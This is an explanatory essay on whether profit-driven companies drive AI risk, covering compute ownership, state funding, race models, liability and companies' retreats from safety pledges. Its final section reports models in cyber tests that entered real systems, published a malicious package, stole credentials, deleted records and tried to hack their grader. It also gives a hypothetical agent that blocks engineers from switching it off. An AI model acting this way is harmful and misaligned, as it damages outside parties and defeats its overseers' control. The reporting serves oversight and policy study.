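# Are private companies the main source of risk in AI development, and would removing them reduce it?

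## Who builds advanced AI, and what would removing private developers mean?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Today these are large models that can write, program, reason about scientific problems and carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. Companies build nearly all of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States are the best known, and Alibaba and DeepSeek are among their Chinese rivals. Many people who fear the technology argue that the danger comes from firms competing for profit, which will take risks that a public body would not. Others reply that governments want the same systems and would build them without the companies, perhaps in secret.

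This dispute is partly about evidence, but much of it comes from people using the same words, including "private", to mean different things. A private developer is any company or other non-state body that builds AI models, including publicly traded companies and non-profit laboratories. "Private actor" is a broader term that covers anyone outside the state who builds or uses AI, including individual criminals.

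### Who owns the models and the machines

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, or 91.6%. Of the other eight, five came from joint teams of company and university researchers, one from a university alone and two from elsewhere. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

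The count comes from a list that Epoch AI, a research group, maintains by hand. The list includes models that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or drew many citations, so "notable" is a looser test than "frontier", and the list doesn't cover every model. *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (Our World in Data, 2026) classifies each model by where its authors work, and counts it as a collaboration when at least 30% of them come from each side. This identifies the researchers' employers but not who funded the work. Because the list covers only known models, it also cannot include a covert programme, meaning state development that a government hides from other states and from the public.

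Ownership of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, is a separate measure of who builds it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large machines that used AI chips and reached at least 1% of the performance of the best such machine at the time. It classes a machine as private if a company owned it, public if a government or university did, and mixed if ownership was shared or a private project drew more than a quarter of its funding from a government. The private share of the machines' total performance rose from just under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%.

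Their data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and a single extra machine can move the totals. Still, the shift is large, and the likeliest bias runs the other way: governments tend to publish more about their computers than companies do, so the true private share may be higher. (A classified state machine would be an exception, and nobody outside can say how many there are.)

Companies only recently overtook governments as owners of the largest AI machines. In 2019 the largest known one was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with hardware worth about $200 million. Government machines held the top place until 2023. By March 2025 the largest was Colossus, which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI, used 200,000 chips and had cost around $7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that public-sector capacity grew 1.8-fold a year over the period, while company capacity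 grew 2.7-fold.

Ownership is also concentrated in a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest "hyperscalers" (companies that run enormous fleets of data centres), held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, converting every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s by comparing peak speeds. This figure and the 80% above measure different things. Pilz and colleagues worked from machines they could identify, whereas Epoch AI starts from chip sales and divides them among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI's method covers much more of the market but involves more guesswork.

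Epoch credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so its ownership figures don't show how much compute OpenAI and Anthropic use, since both own very little of their hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind's at 1.6 million, Anthropic's at 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory's at 1 million and SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI) at 0.6 million, with wide error bars on most of these. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates, more tentatively, that the five together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other workloads. Closing the five laboratories would therefore leave most of the world's AI chips running, and the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic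 rent would return to the cloud companies that own them.

### The state behind the firms

A company can be formally private and still depend heavily on a government, most clearly in China. China's national and local governments run "guidance funds", which buy stakes in firms both to earn a return and to advance the state's industrial goals. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, traced the holdings of 1,863 such funds through up to four layers of intermediaries. The funds had total capital of $912 billion by mid-2023, and between 2000 and 2023 they invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms. A government agency is usually the fund's managing partner, which lets it veto investments. Among the 4,115 AI firms that took both state and private money, the state invested first in about 71% of cases.

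The $184 billion went to a far broader group than the handful of laboratories that train large models. The researchers identified AI firms by searching business registrations for keywords that included "big data", "robotics" and "automation", and about 1.4 million firms matched. The money works out at roughly $19 million per recipient, spread over as much as two decades. The state funds did not single AI out either, since it took 23% of their investment, compared with 21% for private funds. The state money still matters when comparing Chinese and American investment in AI. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, but Stanford HAI cautions that such numbers leave out the guidance funds. In March 2025 China announced a further state fund of $138 billion for AI and other advanced technologies.

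Governments are also customers of AI companies. Work for businesses and public bodies is one of the five revenue streams of China's six leading AI firms, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. In the United States, the federal government spent about $20.4 billion on AI between 2013 and 2024, mostly on research grants. The Defense Department accounted for about 74% of the contract spending in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. By comparison, the big American technology companies spent roughly $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

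Public spending is a poor measure of American government support for AI, however. Chen (2026) argues in *The Big AI State* that the Trump administration, despite its talk of deregulation, runs an ambitious industrial policy for AI. It opens federal land to data centres, shortens environmental reviews, promotes exports of American AI systems and takes equity stakes in firms along the supply chain. Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre venture that includes OpenAI, had no public money, but its backers launched it at the White House. Some writers use "soft nationalisation" for a further step, in which a state gains increasing control over a company that remains privately owned. Based on the figures above, American AI firms still rely mainly on private capital. The balance between public and private funding is harder to determine in China.

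### Three kinds of harm

"Risk" covers at least three things here, and ownership bears on each of them differently.

Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against its developers' intentions and that nobody can correct in time. For example, an AI agent told to keep a computer network running might learn to block the engineers who try to switch it off. The concern grows with the system's ability and is greatest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all mental tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. A flaw in training does the same damage whether the developer is a company or a ministry, so the risk depends on how careful and how hurried the developer is.

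In misuse, people deliberately use AI to do harm through attack, crime or repression, and the system works as they intend. Fraudsters and secret police can both misuse AI, so shutting out private users addresses only part of the problem.

Another risk is concentration of power. A small group in a company or government might use AI to gain wealth or force that courts, voters and rivals can no longer check. This risk depends almost entirely on who owns the AI. Moving frontier AI from several companies into one government could keep it away from criminals, but also give that government more power than any of the companies had.

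### Doing the risky work and being the cause of the risk

The ownership figures are good evidence that companies do most of the risky work. They do not show that removing the companies would reduce the amount of that work or make it safer, though people often draw that conclusion.

Suppose that fuel tankers in some country make a million trips a year, 900,000 by private hauliers and the rest by a state fleet. One trip in 100,000 ends in a serious crash, whoever runs the tanker, so there are ten crashes a year, and nine involve a private haulier. The government then bans private haulage. Filling stations need as much fuel as before, so the state fleet buys the lorries, hires the drivers and makes all million trips, and there are still ten crashes a year.

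The expected harm is the number of trips multiplied by the chance of a crash on each, and a ban helps only if it lowers one or the other. If state drivers on a fixed wage feel no need to rush and crash half as often, the country has five crashes a year. If the state fleet is not inspected and crashes twice as often, it has twenty. A ban could even prevent more than the companies' own share of crashes if the hauliers' haste had been pushing the state fleet to hurry too, because the fleet's original 100,000 trips would also become safer. In AI, this kind of pressure is called a race, in which each side speeds up, and may cut safety work, because it fears that another will get there first.

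For AI, both numbers are in dispute. One is the amount of work. Companies pay for nearly all of it in the United States, so if the government banned them and kept its own budget the same, far less would be done. But the government might raise its budget. The slow growth of public supercomputing since 2019 is only weak evidence that states are not very interested, because over the same years governments could rent what they needed from companies, as Pilz and colleagues point out, and had less reason to build.

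The tanker example also makes any measure that only reduces the amount of work look better than it is. Tanker crashes are separate events, so fewer trips mean fewer crashes. With frontier AI, people often fear a single disaster, when some developer first builds a system it cannot control. Cutting the work by nine tenths might delay that disaster without making it less likely. The delay could be very valuable if people used the time to make the systems safer, but it would do little good otherwise.

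### What "removing" private developers can mean

The narrowest form of removal is a ban on private development that lets governments continue. Nuclear weapons are the familiar example, since no company may own one but nine states have them. Such a ban needs a line between private and public, and the guidance funds would make that line hard to draw. A Chinese start-up with a state fund among its shareholders might count as either, as might an American contractor training a model for the Pentagon. A national ban would also miss developers in other countries. Stanford HAI credits 50 of the notable models of 2025 to the United States and 30 to China, and an American law would not cover the Chinese ones.

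Others mean nationalisation, in which a company or its AI work passes into public ownership. The researchers, models and plans continue under a new owner, so the amount of risky work need not fall. The case for nationalisation therefore has to rest on the work being done more safely or on who ends up holding the power. Some proposals go only partway, such as a bill before the US Senate that would move 50% of the equity in certain AI companies into a public fund, with voting rights and board seats. A government that took over OpenAI or Anthropic would also acquire models, staff and contracts to rent chips, but the chips would still belong to Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other cloud companies.

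The broadest version of removing private developers is a ban that also binds states, so that nobody may build systems beyond an agreed limit. It is the only version that targets the total amount of AI development, wherever it happens. It is also the most demanding, because governments would have to give up something they want for themselves, and each would need a way to verify that the others were complying.

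None of these laws can undo what developers have already published, and copies of open-weight models that people have downloaded would keep working. An open-weight model's trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run it. Among the notable models of 2025, open weights without restrictions were the second most common form of release, after paid or free access through the developer's own service.

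## Why would profit and competition make AI development less safe?

In the tanker example, banning private hauliers helped only if it reduced the number of trips or the chance of a crash on each one. Critics of private AI developers usually argue that they raise the chance of an accident by rushing, because speed earns them money and most of the damage would fall on others.

The complaint about profit and competition combines two separate causes. The profit motive is a developer's wish to earn money for its owners, which a company has even without rivals. Competition is the pressure of knowing that someone else may build the technology first, and two hostile ministries could feel it without making any money. Banning companies would remove the profit motive from AI development, but competition would end only if states didn't continue it.

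### Harm to people outside the sale

A negative externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, illustrates the idea with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger the driver, who chose the car, but also pedestrians, who had no say in the choice and pay Volkswagen nothing for better brakes. A company that cares only about profit will spend too little on protecting outsiders unless somebody makes it pay for hurting them.

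AI can harm many people who have no part in buying or selling it. When a court buys software that scores defendants before trial, biased scores hurt the defendants rather than the court. Other harms, such as a loss of trust in what people read online, are so diffuse that nobody could make any one company pay for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by many governments, makes the same point about harms that come late or are hard to trace to a source. Loss of control would be the extreme case, since nearly everyone at risk would be neither a customer nor a shareholder of the company responsible.

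The standard reply is that customers want products that work. A company whose AI agent deletes a client's files will lose the client, and a company that expects to deal with the same buyers and regulators for years has good reason to protect its reputation. Askell and her co-authors accept this, and also point out that the people in companies would rather not hurt anyone. They assume that firms seek only profit in order to study a bad case, and say they don't find that assumption plausible.

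Their main doubt is about information, because a buyer cannot inspect a neural network for safety, and often the developer and the regulator can't either. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor method if the first serious failure is irreversible. Companies also partly share a reputation. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 hurt the whole American nuclear industry, and Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects a similar AI accident to hurt the whole AI industry, including the careful companies.

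Trout also separates accidents that hurt a product's buyers from those that hurt everyone else, and finds that market forces do much more to prevent the first kind. This seems the right limit on the argument that companies will be careful in order to protect their reputations. That argument applies quite well to the agent that deletes files, but poorly to a model that helps a stranger build a weapon.

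### When the bill is larger than the company

Liability law is supposed to close this gap by making companies pay for the harm they do to outsiders. But a company cannot pay more than it has, and lawyers call it "judgment-proof" when the claims against it exceed that amount.

Suppose a company with assets of $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of an accident that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $100 million, because it can't lose more than its assets. A $1 billion safeguard that halves the risk would be worthwhile for society, since it would prevent $5 billion in expected harm, but it would save the company only $50 million, far less than its price. Askell and colleagues make the same point in a footnote, and add that liability needs a legal system that can still enforce its judgments after the accident.

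The owners of a private company keep the whole gain if a gamble pays off but bear only part of the loss if it fails. A monopolist would have the same incentive to gamble, so this part of the argument is about private companies and their owners rather than competition.

Insurance is the usual answer to judgment-proof companies. Because insurers have to pay claims, they have reason to inspect their clients, charge reckless ones more, refuse the worst and fund safety research. But insured people also tend to take less care, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, collects cases on both sides, including insurers that underpriced risk to win business and insurers that coached clients in box-ticking. Trout prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, that would cover a few large developers for the catastrophic risks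 that ordinary policies exclude. Trout does not expect one to form unless governments require developers to buy such cover.

Even that would only raise the limit on how much could be paid, because a $10 trillion claim would probably bankrupt any insurer.

### Investors, rivals and the people who write the rules

A company that holds back a model for further testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and its investors may object. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, argues that investors expect rising revenue and push companies to expand their share of the market. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he also argues that an AI that cannot act on its own would be safer but would have far fewer commercial uses. Profit therefore affects which systems companies build as well as how fast they build them, and this would be true even of a company with no competitors.

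It is uncertain how much a company loses by delaying a release. Late entrants can copy the leader's research, watch what customers buy and wait until the regulations are clear, and Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can lead some firms to release too early to gain a lead and others to wait too long so that their rivals do the experimenting.

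Drug companies, like AI companies, gain a great deal from being first to market, yet they generally don't compete by cutting safety. Askell and her co-authors think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the minimum level of safety to one that most people accept. If so, competition is dangerous mainly where the rules are weak.

Companies that profit from AI also lobby over its regulation, and if they can keep the rules weak, they can keep minimum safety standards low. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the major AI companies have adopted the language of national security when advising the US government.

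But companies sometimes ask for rules. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down, and the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Critics suspect that regulation would mostly protect the leading firms. A firm may also have a selfish motive that would do the public no harm. It may back a common rule because the rule would hold its rivals back too, as Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, dean of the University of Chicago's public policy school, explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026). A company's call for regulation is therefore weak evidence about its motives.

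### A race with no money in it

The best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), does not include profit. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. After that, only the winner's safety level matters. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

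Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's perfectly safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the leader's advantage Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the other team must drop its own safety to just below s − Δ. It will then win, and its AI will work with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also what the gamble is worth to it. If it stays behind instead, the leader wins, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the trailing team gets s(1 − e). So it stays behind as long as

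s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore hold its safety at its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. The leader can't do better, because if it chose total safety, the trailing team could win with a safety level just under 0.8, and would choose to, since the leader's success is worth nothing to it. The leader would then cut its safety slightly to get back in front, the other team would cut again, and they would stop only when the trailing team had no safety left to cut and the leader had 0.2. If the enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

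The paper also gives formulas for the average risk across all the capabilities the teams might have. The table shows their results for an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, which makes the range of capability twice as wide as the range of safety.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
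| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row of the table. But extra teams can make it safer in a case the table doesn't cover, where teams know only their own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom beats many others.

The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows nothing about its position gains only a small chance of winning from each cut in safety, whereas a team that knows a rival is just behind it knows it has to cut safety to stay ahead. In the model, development is always safest when no team knows its own position or its rivals'. The order of the other two cases varies, and teams that know about every team may be safer than teams that know only about themselves when enmity and μ are both low.

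### Why the model fits states as well as firms

The teams in this model could be companies, armies or universities. They have no revenue or shareholders, and they are not protected by limited liability, since a team that causes a disaster loses everything it values. They race anyway because each would rather take a large risk itself than see a rival succeed.

Hostile states fit that description at least as well as companies do. A firm that loses the race loses business, but its managers and owners still live in the same country under the same laws. A government may believe that a rival state with superintelligence would threaten its existence. Armstrong and his co-authors mention but do not analyze enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. That attitude seems more plausible in a wartime government than among a company's shareholders.

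Their formulas give a rough estimate of what would happen if states replaced companies. If μ stays at 2 and everyone knows everyone's capability, five companies with an enmity of 0.5 face a 45% risk of disaster. Two states with the same enmity would face a 23% risk, but if their enmity were 1, the risk would be 42%, and nearly all of the benefit of having fewer racers would be gone. Nobody has measured enmity, and other values would give different results. Still, the example shows that replacing companies with states could lower the risk by reducing the number of racers while raising it by making them more hostile.

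The model is very simple, as its authors say. Real teams are unsure of each other's abilities and dislike some rivals more than others. They also adjust to one another over years, whereas the model goes straight to the end point of that adjustment. Some omissions are more basic. Precautions in the model always slow a team down and never help it win, though in practice some of them also make a product more reliable and so attract customers. The model has no government to set a minimum standard and no way for teams to sign an agreement. It also assumes a finishing line, while Askell and colleagues think that AI companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, with no final prize.

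The teams also calculate perfectly, unlike people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers play a race, each choosing safe or unsafe development every round. The unsafe option moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned more immediately. It also raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

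The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful with a ceiling of 90% than with one of 60%, but they found no difference. A player's general appetite for risk did not predict unsafe choices either. When they searched the data from 338 participants for other patterns, they found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. There was weaker evidence that falling behind had the same effect. Because the researchers found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, a new experiment is needed to confirm them. Still, the patterns are what one would expect if rivalry alone can make people reckless, since a setback in this game hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

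### Can rivals hold back?

Recent models disagree about whether the prospect of catastrophe slows a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that it does not. A catastrophe would hit every player, whoever caused it, so a player faces the risk whether it moves now or lets a rival move, and the risk cancels out of the decision. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and more firms means more speed and more danger. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. A firm that dropped out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

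Fudenberg and Koh find that the profit motive can make competing firms more cautious when the danger is high enough. In their model, two profit-maximising firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If AI capability runs ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, they race. When it is moderate, they may either race or keep pace with safety knowledge, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader stops and waits for safety knowledge to catch up. Neither firm in the model cares about the public, and each restrains itself only to protect its future profits.

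The difference depends largely on what a firm thinks its own restraint will achieve. Stopping is pointless if a rival will build the dangerous system anyway, but it may be the most profitable choice if it leads the rival to stop too. This also explains why Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Armstrong and his co-authors about the effect of information. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety only once. When firms can watch each other over time, a firm that sees its rival sprint can sprint in reply, and that threat keeps both of them slow. Secrecy weakens the threat and makes a slow pace harder to sustain.

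A model by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, comes closest to measuring how much of the danger comes from competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three laboratories moving from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that beats human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure Gan borrows from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Each laboratory has a selfish incentive to go too fast, because it hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving early and because it bears only part of the danger that its speed creates for all three.

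If the prize no longer depended on speed, the risk would fall to 12%. If each laboratory instead had to account for all the danger its research adds, while still competing for the prize, the risk would fall to 33%. A rule that set one pace for all the laboratories would deal with both problems, lengthening the period to 69 months and reducing the risk to about 6%.

The common rule in this model maximises the laboratories' joint payoff and gives no weight to the public's losses. Even so, three profit-seeking companies that acted as one would be far more careful than the same three in competition, because a catastrophe would destroy what they own too. This result counts against blaming profit itself, but it depends on assumed numbers, and Gan chose the strength of the contest to fit an assumed racing speed. The contest accounts for 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule, averaged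 over the two orders in which one can remove the causes. Its share falls to 44% if the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%.

The risk would fall much less if only one laboratory slowed to the common pace. The other two would still put 35% of their computing power into capability research, down from 50%, and the overall risk would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. Gan is equally doubtful about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so each company would still gain as much as before from going faster.

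Askell and colleagues are more hopeful about cooperation, which they define as keeping to an acceptable level of safety while still competing on everything else. They think developers are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other and when all of them have much to gain from cooperating and much to lose if nobody does. It also helps if a developer loses little by keeping its word alone and gains little by cheating. Their suggestions include joint research on safety problems and more outside oversight of development. Oversight seems the more important of the two, because a company can hardly trust promises it can't check.

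### The same problem between governments

Two competing governments do worse than companies on at least some of the factors in that list. They may trust each other less, and a country that holds back alone fears losing more than market share. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

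Several models produce a race between countries without any profit motive. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as the two players. Its publisher, the policy research organisation RAND, has also described their choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side may speed up for fear that the other will. In an earlier model of states, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), the outcome depends on hostility, much as it does in Armstrong's model. When two states are only moderately hostile, the one behind leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader.

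In the companion model from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a government that has already brought its own companies under a common rule still faces a rival country. In the example, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely, so the government has some room to slow down, but not much. Some rules that make a country's own laboratories safer even raise the risk for the world, because they slow the leader late in the process, when a follower that is still racing can catch up and have very capable systems of its own.

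Both countries would benefit if both paused, but each would be tempted to cheat. The temptation grows during the pause because chips keep accumulating, so a country that broke the agreement could more quickly reach the capability level where development stopped, leaving the other less time to respond. On Gan's assumptions, the two could sustain a voluntary pause for about 19 months, or nearly 32 if monitoring cost half as much. The payoffs to each country are also assumed, so the exact number of months means little.

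Bengio distrusts both companies and governments because either may sacrifice safety to compete. A company may do so for market share, and a military body may do so to keep up with an enemy. Governments might also use AI to dominate other countries or their own political opponents. Bengio therefore proposes that a network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies, rather than companies or governments, research defences against AI systems that escape control. Governments would provide most of the money, and the rules would forbid the laboratories from using AI for military or economic dominance. Bengio wants several laboratories, with some mild competition between them, because a single laboratory might make a fatal mistake that nobody else was strong enough to correct.

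## What does the record of AI companies show?

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit with no shareholders, close to the kind of laboratory Bengio wants. Donations could not pay for the computers it needed, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm. The non-profit controlled this arm and capped what investors could earn from it. In November 2023 the non-profit's board used its control to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within the week. Parekh (2026) calls this episode "The Blip" in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. In October 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the equity and the power to appoint directors.

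This history supports part of the profit argument. Frontier AI costs more than donors will give, so a laboratory without state money probably has to earn a return for investors. The non-profit's legal control also proved weak once the staff wanted to carry on under Altman. This does not prove that OpenAI's models became more dangerous when its structure changed. The promises companies have made and dropped are better evidence of how they behave under pressure.

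### Promises to stop

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a policy on catastrophic risks from its own models. Under the policy, if a model passed a set level of ability, for instance in helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to put stricter safeguards in place before going further. Until February 2026 Anthropic summed this up as a promise not to "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

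Version 3.0 of the policy leaves those words out, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. But it now recommends stronger measures to the whole industry, including security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, and says it will "strive to advance" them. The company also publishes a list of safety goals, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (2026) describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". An April revision, recorded on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* page (2026), makes clear that the company can still pause whenever it thinks fit.

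The old promise was weaker than it sounded, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would ever have paused. They still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation. But on balance they would rather a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it won't keep.

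Anthropic blamed its change of policy on "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. It argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. It also said that tests were often inconclusive about whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the old rule gave the company an incentive not to declare that one had. It added that a single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards in the old policy.

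Other developers retreated as well. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI's safety framework, last updated in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. An internal OpenAI safety group advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough, but the company's leaders can overrule it. The reviewers also judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier promise to pause and that Meta had backed away from such a promise. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the review panel, says in the institute's summary that companies now plan to release new systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

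The clauses about competitors point to rivalry more than to greed, since a company without competitors would have no use for them. But a company that only wanted revenue would also cite competition as its reason. A rough test of a company's motive is whether it asks for rules that would bind every company, including itself. Early in 2026, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing this less than its own argument required. By November, Amodei (2026) was proposing laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments and outside audits and limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI. This helps Anthropic's case a little, although such laws would also hold back its rivals.

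In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement that described each company, and each country, as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development.

Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also reversed their earlier bans on military work, according to the Future of Life Institute. Money was presumably one reason. But the customers were governments, so the reversals are poor evidence that states would use AI more cautiously than companies do. Anthropic kept some limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost a Pentagon contract over them.

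### What companies disclose

Outsiders can judge a developer only by what it discloses, and most large developers have been disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores companies out of 100 for the information they publish about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

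Part of that fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. In 2024 every company in the index prepared its own report, and these reports often revealed new information. In 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies. Still, most companies that appeared in both years scored lower the second time. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had released before. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much compute and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. So there was a real decline, but it is unclear how many of the 18 points it accounts for.

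Companies were most secretive about their training data, their compute and the effects of their models after release. Information about the first two would help competitors, so companies have an obvious commercial reason to withhold it. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to make companies more open about many of these topics.

Yet the most open companies also seek profit. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, and Writer and AI21 Labs came next. All three sell mainly to other businesses. Corporate buyers probably ask more questions before signing a contract than people do before using a free chatbot. If so, the profit motive encourages openness in the business market and discourages it in the consumer market.

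### Models that broke out of their tests

Several alarming events in 2026 happened during safety testing. Developers test whether a model could carry out cyberattacks by giving it a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which it must break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models entered real systems during such exercises. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

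In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 signed up with a free email provider and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a real security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation.

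Anthropic later reran Mythos 5 from various points in the exercise, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It then downloaded user data and deleted records.

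Other companies had similar accidents. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that in this incident a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that was grading it. CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September that Meta and Google had later confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

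None of these accidents has an obvious commercial motive. Leaving an internet connection open earns nothing, and the companies were running the tests to find out how dangerous their models were. But Anthropic's account suggests that supervision was thin. The runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work each. One incident took place in January 2026, and the company found it only in August. Its pre-release checks had not shown that its models could behave this badly. The company might have noticed sooner if it had been in less of a hurry, or if it had worked at the same pace with better procedures.

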